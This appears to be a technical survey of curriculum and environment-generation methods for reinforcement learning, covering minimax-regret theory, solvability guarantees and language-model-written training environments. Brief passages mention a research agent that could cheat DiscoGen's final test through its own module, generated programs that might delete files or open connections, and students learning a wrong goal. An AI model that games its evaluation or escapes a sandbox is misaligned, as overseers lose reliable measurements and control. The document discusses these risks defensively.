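The simulator must also be free of faults that an agent or generator could exploit. For example, a wall forces an agent to take a detour only if the collision code works. This is harder to check in a physics simulator such as XLand, where one bug made a test task impossible.

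Even without a bug, a designer can draw the wrong conclusion from a layout. One XLand test world had no ramp to the upper floor, but the agent used a slab to climb up. The missing ramp therefore did not guarantee that the floor was unreachable. Designers can safely rely only on properties of what can happen in the simulator, and these are harder to determine from the encoding.

The argument also applies to each level individually, so it does not guarantee that levels appear in the right proportions. In the apple and banana experiment, every level was legitimate, but a selection rule could still teach the student to choose the wrong fruit by showing it too many apple levels.

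### Three kinds of assurance

The table sorts the properties of each system's generated tasks by whether designers could guarantee them. The encoding and the simulator guarantee those in the first column. Those in the second depend on a reward or filter working as intended, and nothing in the system guarantees those in the third.

| System | By construction | By incentive or filter only | Not at all |
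|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED (mazes) | One agent, one goal, at most 50 walls; fixed reward and time limit | A route to the goal; difficulty just beyond the protagonist | Good behavior in mazes outside Θ, such as those with 72 walls |
| Prioritized level replay (Procgen) | The game's objects and reward; whatever its code ensures for every seed | Levels at the edge of the student's ability | Which features of the levels the student comes to rely on |
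| ACCEL | One agent and one goal in mazes; stumps up to 5 and pits up to 10 for the walker | Solvable levels of moderate difficulty | Good behavior on terrain that the settings cannot describe |
| POET | Stumps up to 5 and gaps up to 10; fixed reward formula | A score of 50 to 300 when a course joins the population | A proper gait: one walker shuffled along without standing up |
| XLand (2021) | Goals from a fixed vocabulary; reward of 0 or 1 at each of 900 steps | Tasks that the agent seldom masters and a random policy fails | No way around an obstacle, such as a slab that serves as a ramp |

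The examples in the last column differ, but all five systems leave open whether a level contains a shortcut, what the student learns from it, and how the student behaves outside Θ.

Designers can never guarantee that every generated task has suitable difficulty, because difficulty depends on a student that keeps changing. They could guarantee solvability, since it's a property of the level alone, at least where no other players are involved. PAIRED's designers instead relied on regret for solvability and supported that choice with two theorems.

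### Success, failure and the largest regret

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing a policy. For each policy, find the level in Θ where its regret is largest, then choose the policy for which this largest regret is smallest. Dennis and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that the rule favors policies that succeed, under three conditions:

- Every possible return counts as a success or a failure, and every success is worth more than every failure.
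- Returns within each class differ by less than C, the gap between the worst success and the best failure.
- Some policy succeeds on every level where success is possible.

Any minimax-regret policy then succeeds on every solvable level. The policy from the third condition succeeds on all of them, so its regret on any level is at most the difference in return between two successes or, if the level is unsolvable, between two failures. Both differences are less than C, so its regret is below C everywhere. A policy that fails on a solvable level has a regret of at least C there, so it cannot minimize worst-case regret.

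Dennis and colleagues illustrate this with six policies on five levels. Scores from 75 to 100 count as success, and scores from −1 to 0 count as failure. The last two columns follow from their payoffs:

| Policy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 25 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
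| C | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| D | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| E | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| F | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 100 |

The best available score is 100 on every level, so policy A always has a regret of 25. Policy B has a regret of 100 on the first level and zero on the other four. Minimax regret selects A, which never fails, while maximizing the average score selects a policy that fails on one level. Changing how often each level appears can't make A the best policy on average. Under any distribution of levels, A averages 75 and the mean of the other five policies is 80, so at least one of them beats A.

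The result changes if the student can randomize. If it picks one of the policies B to F with equal probability before each episode, its expected return is 80 on every level and its expected regret is 20, lower than A's 25. Under minimax regret, a student that fails in one episode out of five now ranks above one that never fails. This is consistent with the theorem, because randomizing breaks the first condition. An even mix of B and C, for example, has an expected return of 50 on level 1, which is neither a success nor a failure. But the exception matters in practice. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* that the original analysis assumes deterministic policies, whereas PAIRED trains networks that choose their actions at random.

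PAIRED's own maze reward doesn't meet the second condition either. With a limit of 250 steps, successes earn between 0.1 and 0.996, depending on speed, and failure earns 0. Two successes can differ by almost 0.9, but the worst success earns only 0.1 more than failure. A minimax-regret policy might therefore fail a maze with a long solution if that made it faster in mazes with short ones. If discounting is ignored, replacing the factor of 0.9 in the reward formula with any number up to 0.5 would satisfy the condition. But the time penalty also makes the adversary prefer easy mazes, so a smaller penalty would weaken the curriculum.

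### An equilibrium that training may not reach

Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the protagonist in PAIRED has a minimax regret policy, meaning one that minimizes the largest regret over Θ. The three agents must be at a Nash equilibrium, where none can gain by changing its policy alone. The adversary and the antagonist must also be unable to gain by changing their policies together.

The 3×3 grid shows why the theorem needs the assumption about joint changes. Suppose the adversary always seals the goal in a corner, and the protagonist and antagonist have both learned to stand still on every level. Neither can gain by moving, since the goal is out of reach. The adversary cannot gain by choosing another level, since both would stand still there too. This is a Nash equilibrium in which the protagonist fails on every level. The assumption rules it out because the adversary and antagonist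 could gain by changing together, with the adversary choosing an easy level and the antagonist solving it.

In an appendix, Dennis and colleagues drop the extra assumption and prove a weaker result, that at equilibrium the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. This also holds in the example, where both score zero, so the result is useful only if the antagonist is capable.

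Neither theorem shows that training will reach an equilibrium. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that learning with several agents may not converge. Monette and colleagues argue that PAIRED is unlikely to converge, because the student and the generator are both neural networks. Convergence proofs usually need the objective to have a simple shape for at least one side, such as a single maximum for the generator, and PAIRED's objective does not.

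Monette and colleagues' alternative, NCC, replaces the generator's network with a list of probabilities, one for each level in a fixed, finite set. A bonus for spreading out the probabilities gives the generator's objective a single peak, and the generator learns with much larger steps than the student. They prove that some policy found during the run, though not necessarily the final one, will be close to a local solution, where small changes to the student no longer help.

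The proof requires every level in the set to keep at least a small probability of being chosen, so if the set contains an unsolvable level, the student will keep meeting it. It also covers only the levels in the set, which are a tiny fraction of a large Θ. Because a fixed set might contain few useful levels, Monette and colleagues let new levels replace old ones in most of their experiments, although the proof does not allow this. NCC with exact regret did clearly better than the other methods on the hardest solvable mazes.

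Stronger results exist for games small enough to write out as a payoff table. *Cautious Optimism* (2025) recounts that standard learning rules approach equilibrium in such games when two players have opposite interests, but no rule under which players learn independently can guarantee this in all games. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) proves that, with high probability, two opposed players' current strategies come within ε of equilibrium and stay there. This takes on the order of d/ε² rounds when each player has d options, ignoring logarithmic factors.

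For the 2,088 levels of the small grid and an ε of 0.1, that would be about 209,000 rounds, provided the student had no more than 2,088 possible policies. PAIRED's maze has 6 × 10⁴⁷ levels, and the student has far more possible policies than that, so the size of the space is an obstacle to a proof of this kind.

### When the largest regret cannot shrink

Even an exact solution can leave the student with poor skills. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, add T-shaped mazes to a set of ordinary ones. At the junction, the student must turn left or right without knowing where the goal is. The correct turn earns 1 and the wrong one −1, so a student that guesses averages 0 and has a regret of 1 in both versions of the T-maze. Its regret in an ordinary maze cannot exceed 0.9. A generator that maximizes regret will therefore keep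 choosing T-mazes, from which the student can learn nothing more, and may never teach it to solve the ordinary ones. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

They show the same effect in a game with 64 levers, one of which is correct. Pulling the correct lever earns 1 and pulling any other earns −1. In some levels the student can see which lever is correct. In the others it cannot, and all rewards are ten times as large. The largest possible regret on a visible level is 2. On a hidden level, guessing earns an average of

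10 × (1 − 63)/64 ≈ −9.7

compared with a best possible return of 10, for a regret of about 19.7. Robust replay, using exact regret as its score, trained almost entirely on hidden levels. Its students then failed on visible levels too, although the answer was in front of them. They still satisfied minimax regret, because nothing could reduce their regret on the hidden levels.

The remedy that Beukman and colleagues propose, ReMiDi, solves a series of games:

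1. Find a minimax-regret policy and note which levels the generator uses against it.
2. Keep the policy's behavior fixed in every situation that can arise on those levels.
3. Set those levels aside, and minimize the largest regret on the remaining ones by changing only the rest of the policy's behavior.
4. Repeat until no levels remain.

Beukman and colleagues prove that each round of ReMiDi preserves the original regret guarantee and never raises the largest regret among the remaining levels. In the lever game, ReMiDi's students chose the correct lever every time they could see it. But the proof assumes an equilibrium in every round, and the number of rounds could be as large as the number of levels. The method also requires a way to determine whether a given sequence of observations could have come from a level it has set aside. In practice, Beukman and colleagues stopped after a few rounds.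 They acknowledge that stagnation had not been a major problem in earlier benchmarks, partly because crude estimates of regret hide it.

Sometimes a designer can avoid the problem by changing Θ. In another of their experiments, the generator could blindfold the student by blanking out its observations, and robust replay trained almost exclusively on blindfolded levels. Removing the blindfold setting would prevent this, whatever rule selects the levels, but the designer can't remove it if the student will face missing information after training.

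### Limits on tasks and limits on learned behavior

Even if a designer makes sure that every level is solvable and that the student scores well on all of them, the student may be pursuing a different goal from the one the designer intended. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a mouse that is rewarded for reaching cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner. In those mazes, a mouse that heads for the corner collects the same reward as one that seeks the cheese, but the two behave very differently when the cheese is somewhere else.

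If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of training levels, a mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 in average return. Training rarely gets that close to the optimum, so the mouse may learn the wrong goal. But its regret can be close to 1 in a maze with the cheese elsewhere. A generator that maximizes regret will choose those mazes until the mouse learns to look for cheese.

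Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum possible, its average return is within ε of the best possible under any distribution of levels in Θ. The result assumes that the reward is correct even in unusual levels and that the student can see the whole level, though a modified version covers students that cannot.

Designers can guarantee properties only of the levels that Θ can express. If the encoding always puts the cheese in the corner, a mouse that seeks only the corner scores perfectly on every expressible level, and no rule for selecting levels can distinguish it from a mouse that seeks the cheese. Restricting the parameter space makes it easier to guarantee properties of the levels, but it can make it harder to tell what the student has learned from them.

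Experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues support this. In the cheese-in-the-corner mazes, domain randomization taught the intended goal only when the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of training levels. With robust replay and ACCEL, 1% was enough. Below 1%, some versions also failed because the starting generator rarely placed the cheese outside the corner. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not move the cheese out of the corner. When the researchers allowed edits that could, ACCEL was able to teach the intended goal even though the starting generator always placed the cheese in the corner.

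Regret-based selection did not always help. In a game about collecting keys to open chests, ACCEL with an ordinary regret estimate did worse than domain randomization. That estimate uses the student's best return so far on a level, and the student rarely got a high return by chance on levels where the difference between the goals mattered.

*Unsupervised Environment Design for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post, also objects that every training run uses a finite set of levels. A student that recognizes each level and applies a memorized solution has zero regret on that set, so it satisfies minimax regret there, but it may fail on a new level. The theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues excludes such a student only if its regret is low across all of Θ, which no run can test directly when the space contains 6 × 10⁴⁷ mazes.

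The same post describes a cave where plants tend to grow near the exit and lava lies deep inside. A generator that can put any tile anywhere might surround exits with lava to make levels harder, which would teach the student to search in the wrong direction. The researchers address this with DRED, which trains a generative model on sample levels and uses it to produce similar ones. This makes unsuitable levels less likely but does not rule them out. A designer who can state the requirement exactly, such as no lava within three tiles of the exit, can enforce it in every level.

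### Writing requirements into the generator

Designers can also enforce solvability this way. In PAIRED's mazes, the program could search for a route to the goal after each wall placement and reject any wall that blocks the last route. The maze starts with an open route and every accepted wall leaves one open, so every finished maze is solvable. The rule would exclude no solvable maze, because a route open in the finished maze is also open at every earlier stage. The check would take at most fifty searches of 169 tiles per maze.

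In the mazes with a key and a locked door, many layouts let the student walk around the door. A similar check would detect this shortcut by treating the door as a wall and searching for a route to the goal. If there is no route, the student must use the key.

*RRT-Based Game Level Analysis, Visualization, and Visual Refinement* (Bauer and Popović, 2012) lists both concerns among the questions that game designers ask about a level: whether the goal is attainable, and whether players can get around a difficult part. A single route proves that a level is solvable, but ruling out a shortcut requires showing that every route includes the difficult part. A complete search can do this on a grid, but the possible routes are much harder to list in XLand, where the agent can throw objects and climb on them.

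Writing a separate check for each property soon becomes laborious. *Answer Set Programming for Procedural Content Generation* (Smith and Mateas, 2011) describes a general method in which the designer writes logical rules for what a level may contain and constraints it must never violate. A general-purpose solver then finds levels that satisfy all of them.

Their main example is a 6×6 grid of colored tiles. The player may step between neighboring tiles only if their colors match or are adjacent on a six-color wheel. Five lines of code define the possible grids, each with one start and one finish. Further rules describe how a player moves. One constraint rejects every grid that the player cannot complete, and another rejects those with a solution shorter than 22 steps.

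The solver builds a level piece by piece and can reject an unfinished one. Suppose that, in a maze like PAIRED's, the solver has put the agent in a particular corner and walls on both neighboring tiles. The agent cannot reach a goal on any other tile, however the maze is finished. By abandoning this maze, the solver rules out about 3 × 10⁴⁴ complete mazes without building them.

If a complete search finds no solution, that is a proof that none exists. Smith and Mateas used this to prove that no colored maze has a shortest solution above a certain length. The time required varied enormously:

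| Task | Time on one processor core |
|---|---|
| Generate and draw one 6×6 maze with a solution of 20 to 35 steps | 0.25 seconds |
| Generate 10,000 different mazes of this kind | 1 second |
| Find a 6×6 maze with the longest possible solution (35 steps) | 2.5 seconds |
| Search for long solutions on a 21×21 grid | 2 hours to reach 114 steps |

An earlier evolutionary generator had found a 292-step maze at the larger size, though its running time is unknown. In the worst case, a solver's running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Smith and Mateas report that practical design problems are usually much easier than the worst case, but Smith and Bryson still describe scalability as an open issue in *A Logical Approach to Building Dungeons*.

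The method also guarantees only the properties that someone has thought to specify. In *Variations Forever*, a game that generates the rules of small arcade games, the solver sometimes combined the goal of escaping with a ring of walls that made escape impossible. The designers could add a constraint against this once they had recognized the pattern. Other properties are hard to describe in logic at all. Smith and Mateas list ways in which a maze can be too easy instead of trying to define how difficult it is.

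### What a sample of levels can show

A designer who doesn't know what to forbid can start by looking at what the generator produces. In *Analyzing the Expressive Range of a Level Generator*, Smith and Whitehead (2010) generate many levels, score each on a few measures, and plot how often each combination of scores occurs. They tested this on Launchpad, their level generator for platform games. Most of their plots use 10,000 levels and two measures: how closely the platforms follow a straight line and how forgiving the level is.

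The plots showed an unexpected bias toward straight levels. Smith and Whitehead traced it to a late change that made the program slightly more likely to repeat an element it had just used. They had considered the change minor and write that they would not have noticed its effect without the plots.

The designers could tell from Launchpad's algorithm, without the sample, that the levels were playable, because the algorithm places platforms according to a model of how far the player can jump. They could also tell from the algorithm that no level lets the player turn around or choose between paths.

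A sample can also miss rare flaws. If 10,000 random levels contain no unsolvable one, the true rate is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. In a space the size of PAIRED's, 0.03% is still about 2 × 10⁴⁴ mazes, and an adversary might seek them out. The choice of measures also matters, as *Why Oatmeal is Cheap* (2023) cautions, because two levels with the same scores may differ in some way that nobody measured.

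Sampling and constraints work well together. In *Graph-based Generation of Action-Adventure Dungeon Levels using Answer Set Programming*, Smith, Padget and Vidler (2018) generated dungeons with a solver and then plotted the results using expressive-range analysis. The constraints enforce requirements that designers already know, and the plots can help them find new ones.

### Spaces too large to enumerate

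Designers can prove that every task in a space has a certain property even when the space is too large to check task by task. XLand 2.0 has at least 10⁴⁰ combinations of goals and rules, and checking a billion of them per second would take about 3 × 10²³ years. In the 2021 version of XLand, however, every goal gives a reward of 0 or 1 at each of 900 time steps, so a player's total reward before discounting always lies between 0 and 900. This one-line proof would be no longer if the designers added a thousand new statements to the goal language.

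Solvers can also prove properties of large spaces. The 6×6 colored grids have about 10³¹ possible settings before any constraints, and the solver still determined the longest possible solution in seconds. The 21×21 grids have about 10³⁴⁸, and there the search for long solutions stalled. Size matters less for a limit on each part of a level, which is easy to prove at any scale, than for the length of the shortest route, which depends on how all the parts fit together.

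Interactions make guarantees harder in XLand. A designer can prove that no goal will involve a slab, but to prove that every task is solvable, the designer would need to know how each co-player responds to anything the student might do.

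## Generators that write code, compared on the same guarantees

A designer can prove properties of every PAIRED maze because the adversary outputs only a list of grid positions. In some newer generators, a language model instead writes the code for each environment, and the training system runs it. DiscoGen, like PAIRED, fills in a list of settings, although its tasks are far more complicated than mazes.

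### DiscoGen: research tasks from a configuration file

Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, describe DiscoGen, a generator for AI agents that do machine-learning research. The agent has to write part of a learning algorithm, such as the loss function (the quantity that training minimizes). It tries out ideas on some datasets, and DiscoGen then scores the finished algorithm on datasets that the agent has not seen. Seven settings define a task:

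- the domain, such as language modelling or greenhouse gas prediction;
- the modules of the algorithm that the agent must write;
- the datasets for development;
- the datasets for the final test;
- the backend, a variant of the code such as a network with memory;
- the measure of success, which is the final score, the energy used or the time taken;
- the starting point, which is either a working standard version of each module or an empty template.

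For a domain with m modules, d datasets and b backends, the number of tasks is

N = 2 × 3 × b × (2ᵐ − 1) × (3ᵈ − 2ᵈ⁺¹ + 1)

Each task uses one of two starting points and one of three measures. Each module is either open or fixed, and at least one must be open. Each dataset is used for development, for testing or not at all, and development and testing each need at least one dataset. Greenhouse gas prediction has two modules, four datasets and one backend. Its modules can be set in 3 ways and its datasets assigned in 50 ways, so it has 2 × 3 × 3 × 50 = 900 tasks.

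The 14 domains have 99,299,115,384 tasks in total, but 98% belong to multi-agent reinforcement learning, which has 17 datasets. Each extra dataset nearly triples the number of tasks. If tasks were drawn uniformly, twelve of the domains combined would come up less than once in a thousand draws, so Goldie and colleagues recommend choosing the domain first. Tasks that differ only in their datasets or other settings require the same modules, and there are only 464 different sets of modules that an agent might have to write.

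Goldie and colleagues argue that different datasets make tasks different, because changing the datasets changes which agents do best. But their rankings have only four entries (three language models and the standard algorithm), so chance could explain much of the change.

People wrote everything in DiscoGen outside the seven settings, including the scoring code. The agent can edit any file while it works, but DiscoGen rebuilds all files except the open modules before the final test. It also creates the test portion only after the agent has finished. These steps make cheating harder, but the agent could still cheat through its own module, which is code that runs during the test.

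DiscoGen comes close to guaranteeing solvability. Every open module has a standard version that fits the rest of the code, so the agent could always submit that. This argument covers all 99 billion tasks if the standard modules run on every dataset, but it doesn't show that an agent can improve on the standard version. Goldie and colleagues rely on the narrower argument that at least one of the three models produced a valid solution to each of the roughly 70 tasks in their benchmark.

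### Dreaming in Code: programs inside a fixed game

Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, use a language model to write training environments for Craftax. In this survival game, the player gathers resources, makes tools and descends through nine floors of increasingly dangerous creatures. Their method, DiCode, works as follows:

1. It picks a parent program from an archive. The student must solve the parent at least half the time, and any existing offspring of that parent less than a quarter of the time.
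2. The language model reads the parent's description and the student's success rates, and describes a new environment in words.
3. The model turns the description into a Python program.
4. The student plays briefly in the new environment. DiCode discards the program if it fails to compile or crashes.

A fifth of the simulation always runs the real game, and the rest runs new and archived programs. Each program generates a new layout every episode, so it defines a distribution of levels.

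The code can change three things:

- **The start.** Fifteen functions place blocks and creatures, choose the floor and fill the player's inventory.
- **The mechanics.** Twelve numbers control such things as how much damage creatures do and how fast the player gets hungry.
- **The goal.** The model picks from the game's 67 achievements, and the student must complete all those it picks.

The model does not write the reward. The student receives the game's usual rewards, except for achievements that the starting position already satisfies, plus a bonus for reaching the goal. The bonus is twice the student's average return on the real game in the previous cycle, or a set minimum if that is higher. Without the bonus, students collected the easy rewards and ignored the goal.

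Mitsides and colleagues let the model change the game's mechanics only through a list of twelve parameters. They tell the model in the prompt that the game's logic is fixed and that it cannot, for example, make zombies fly. For the mechanics, their description of the search space as the "unbounded and expressive space of executable code" therefore overstates what the interface allows. The parameters have minimum values but no maximums, unlike those for POET's stumps and gaps. A zombie normally does 2 points of damage and a new player has 9 points of health, so a damage multiplier of 4.5 already makes a single hit fatal.

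About 60% of the programs pass the trial run. DiCode requests twelve programs for every ten places, fills about seven on average, and uses archived environments for the rest. It does not repair failed programs.

A program can pass its checks and still not do what its description calls for. One published example requires the student to place a crafting table and a furnace, yet lists both achievements as already complete. If the reward follows that list, the student earns nothing for placing them. Another program puts two gnome warriors near where the player should arrive on the next floor. But the game places its ladders at random, and the program does not move them, so the player may arrive somewhere else.

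DiCode does not check in advance whether an environment can be solved. It scores each environment by p(1 − p), where p is the student's success rate. The score peaks at 0.25 when the student succeeds half the time and is zero when it never succeeds. An impossible environment therefore loses priority, but only after the student has spent time on it. A solvable environment that the student always fails also scores zero.

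### What the DiCode results compare

After 2 billion training steps, DiCode's students averaged a return of 48.55 on unseen Craftax worlds, compared with 41.59 for the best competing method. They reached the Gnomish Mines in 32% of episodes, compared with 9%, and defeated a gnome warrior in 15%, compared with 0%. The best competing method by average return was ordinary training on the real game, with no curriculum. DiCode took about 32 hours, compared with 9 for ordinary training on the same hardware, largely because it had to compile new code throughout the run.

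Mitsides and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which mattered:

| Version | Mean return |
|---|---|
| Full DiCode | 48.55 |
| Parent program chosen at random | 46.44 |
| Model chooses only the goal | 42.82 |
| Model sees neither the parent nor the student's results | 41.12 |

Most of DiCode's gain disappears when the model can't change the starting position and the mechanics. The rival curriculum methods couldn't change these either, since they chose only the random seed for the terrain. The main comparison therefore can't separate the effect of writing code from the effect of controlling far more of the game. A conventional generator with settings for the inventory, the nearby creatures and the twelve multipliers might achieve part of the same gain. Mitsides and colleagues did not report a comparison with one, so their results are better evidence that a wider range of environments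 helps than that writing code does.

### OMNI-EPIC: the success test as code

OMNI-EPIC, which Faldor, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives the language model more freedom than DiCode does. The model writes the environment, the reward function and the test of success as Python code for a physics simulator. One of its example tasks is an obstacle course that rewards a robot for crossing quickly without touching red objects. The model can write this task without a predefined list that includes "red" or "touching". The stated aim was a system that could, in principle, create any task that a computer can simulate.

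When the success test is code, an error in it can cause errors in the rest of the system. Suppose the task is to climb onto a table, and the test checks whether the robot is more than a meter above the ground. If the program starts the robot on a ledge 1.2 meters high, the robot succeeds without moving. The program runs without errors and the success rate is 100%, so a rule that selects tasks by success rate would treat climbing as a skill the student has mastered.

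In DiCode, people wrote the tests for all 67 achievements. A poor choice of goal can therefore produce a useless task, but it cannot change what counts as defeating a zombie as long as the program keeps to its interface. Python allows a program to replace the success test it inherits, although DiCode's instructions do not ask for this. A designer could prevent it by rejecting any program that defines its own success test.

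### The five points compared

| | PAIRED (mazes) | DiscoGen | Dreaming in Code | OMNI-EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object types | Walls, one agent, one goal | Listed modules and datasets | The game's 37 block types and 19 creatures | Whatever the model can build in the simulator |
| Reward form | One fixed formula | Measures written by people | Fixed formula, with goals from 67 achievements | Written by the model |
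| Ranges | At most 50 walls | Finite lists | Minimums but no maximums for the mechanics | Set separately by each program |
| Solvability | Encouraged by regret | A standard solution for every task | Estimated from the student's success rate | Depends partly on a success test that may be wrong |
| Effects outside the simulator | None from a list of positions | None from the settings; the agent's code needs a container | Depends on how the system isolates the program | Depends on how the system isolates the program |

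PAIRED's parameter list automatically provided four of these guarantees, but not solvability. DiscoGen guarantees solvability only because people had already written a working solution for each module. Even XLand's production rules, which change what happens when objects meet, were entries in a list that a designer could inspect.

In DiCode, the guarantees on object types and reward come from the game engine, which the model is not supposed to rewrite. Limits on ranges need explicit checks, and adding maximum values for the twelve mechanics would take only a few lines of code. In OMNI-EPIC, a designer would have to check the objects, the reward and the ranges separately for each program.

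The last row has no counterpart in the older systems' parameter lists. An ordinary Python program can delete a file or open a network connection, which a list of 52 positions cannot do. A trial run might miss this, because a program could delete a file and still return a valid world. The program therefore has to run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and connections it can reach. DiscoGen runs its research agent in a container for the same reason, but its untrusted code comes from the student, not the task generator.

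More thorough testing cannot fully replace the lost guarantees. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program in a general-purpose language whether its behavior has a given non-trivial property. A designer can still check many individual programs, or restrict the language to make checking easier. But one successful run of a DiCode program tests only one of the layouts it may produce.

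Checking the program's output would recover more of the guarantees. A DiCode program returns its starting position as data, so the system could run the program in a sandbox, check that the data contain only allowed objects and values, and pass only the data to the simulator. The simulator would then receive something much like a PAIRED level. But the system would have to check every new layout, whereas a proof about a parameter list covers all layouts at once.

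Checking environments individually also doesn't show how the whole collection affects training. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that builders of large environment collections for agents that use images typically check whether each environment runs or gives a reliable reward. In the paper's experiments with a pool of 200 environments, training on more types of environment sometimes made agents worse, even though total computation stayed the same.

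### Invention and control

Wang and colleagues treated POET's fixed encoding as an obstacle to continued invention. Mitsides and colleagues likewise call methods that search a few parameters restrictive for open-ended worlds. They list their own fixed game engine as a limitation because the model cannot create new physical laws.

Yet they also advise designers to keep the interface small so that more programs compile, and to bound the parameters of a physics simulator to prevent degenerate environments. They recommend these limits for reliability, but a designer worried about safety might choose the same ones.

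Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune helped create POET, and Clune later worked on OMNI-EPIC. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), they and Adrien Ecoffet ask whether people can predictably control the creativity of a search that keeps producing new things. The question applies equally to generated tasks. Sheth and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* that open-ended systems are hard to predict and control because they keep changing and build on their own output.

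Guarantees by construction conflict with continued invention because they require someone to describe the possible tasks in advance, while continued invention is meant to produce tasks that nobody described. A designer can partly avoid this conflict by leaving one part of a task open-ended, such as the shape of the ground in Enhanced POET, and keeping guarantees about the rest.

Neither of these safety papers appears to defend fixed parameter spaces as a safety measure, nor do the papers that introduced the five older systems. Where the older papers explain their limits, the reasons are mostly about making training work.

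Goldie and colleagues make such a defense, but only in 2026. They write that DiscoGen's tasks are constrained because people selected the underlying code, and that they do not believe anyone could sample an unsafe task from the current 14 domains. They add that this could change as other people contribute domains. Their claim is practical to check because every task recombines known parts, so a reviewer would have to examine 14 codebases with about 60 modules and 97 datasets rather than 99 billion separate tasks.

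This defense doesn't cover what an agent learns from the tasks. Goldie and colleagues used DiscoGen tasks to improve a research agent's instructions, then tested the agent on four domains they had held out. The agent produced valid solutions in 72% of attempts with instructions developed on 30 tasks, and in 65% with instructions developed on a single task. The gain is modest, and the confidence intervals for the two versions' test ratings overlap, but it suggests that skills learned within a fixed set of tasks can carry over to tasks outside it.
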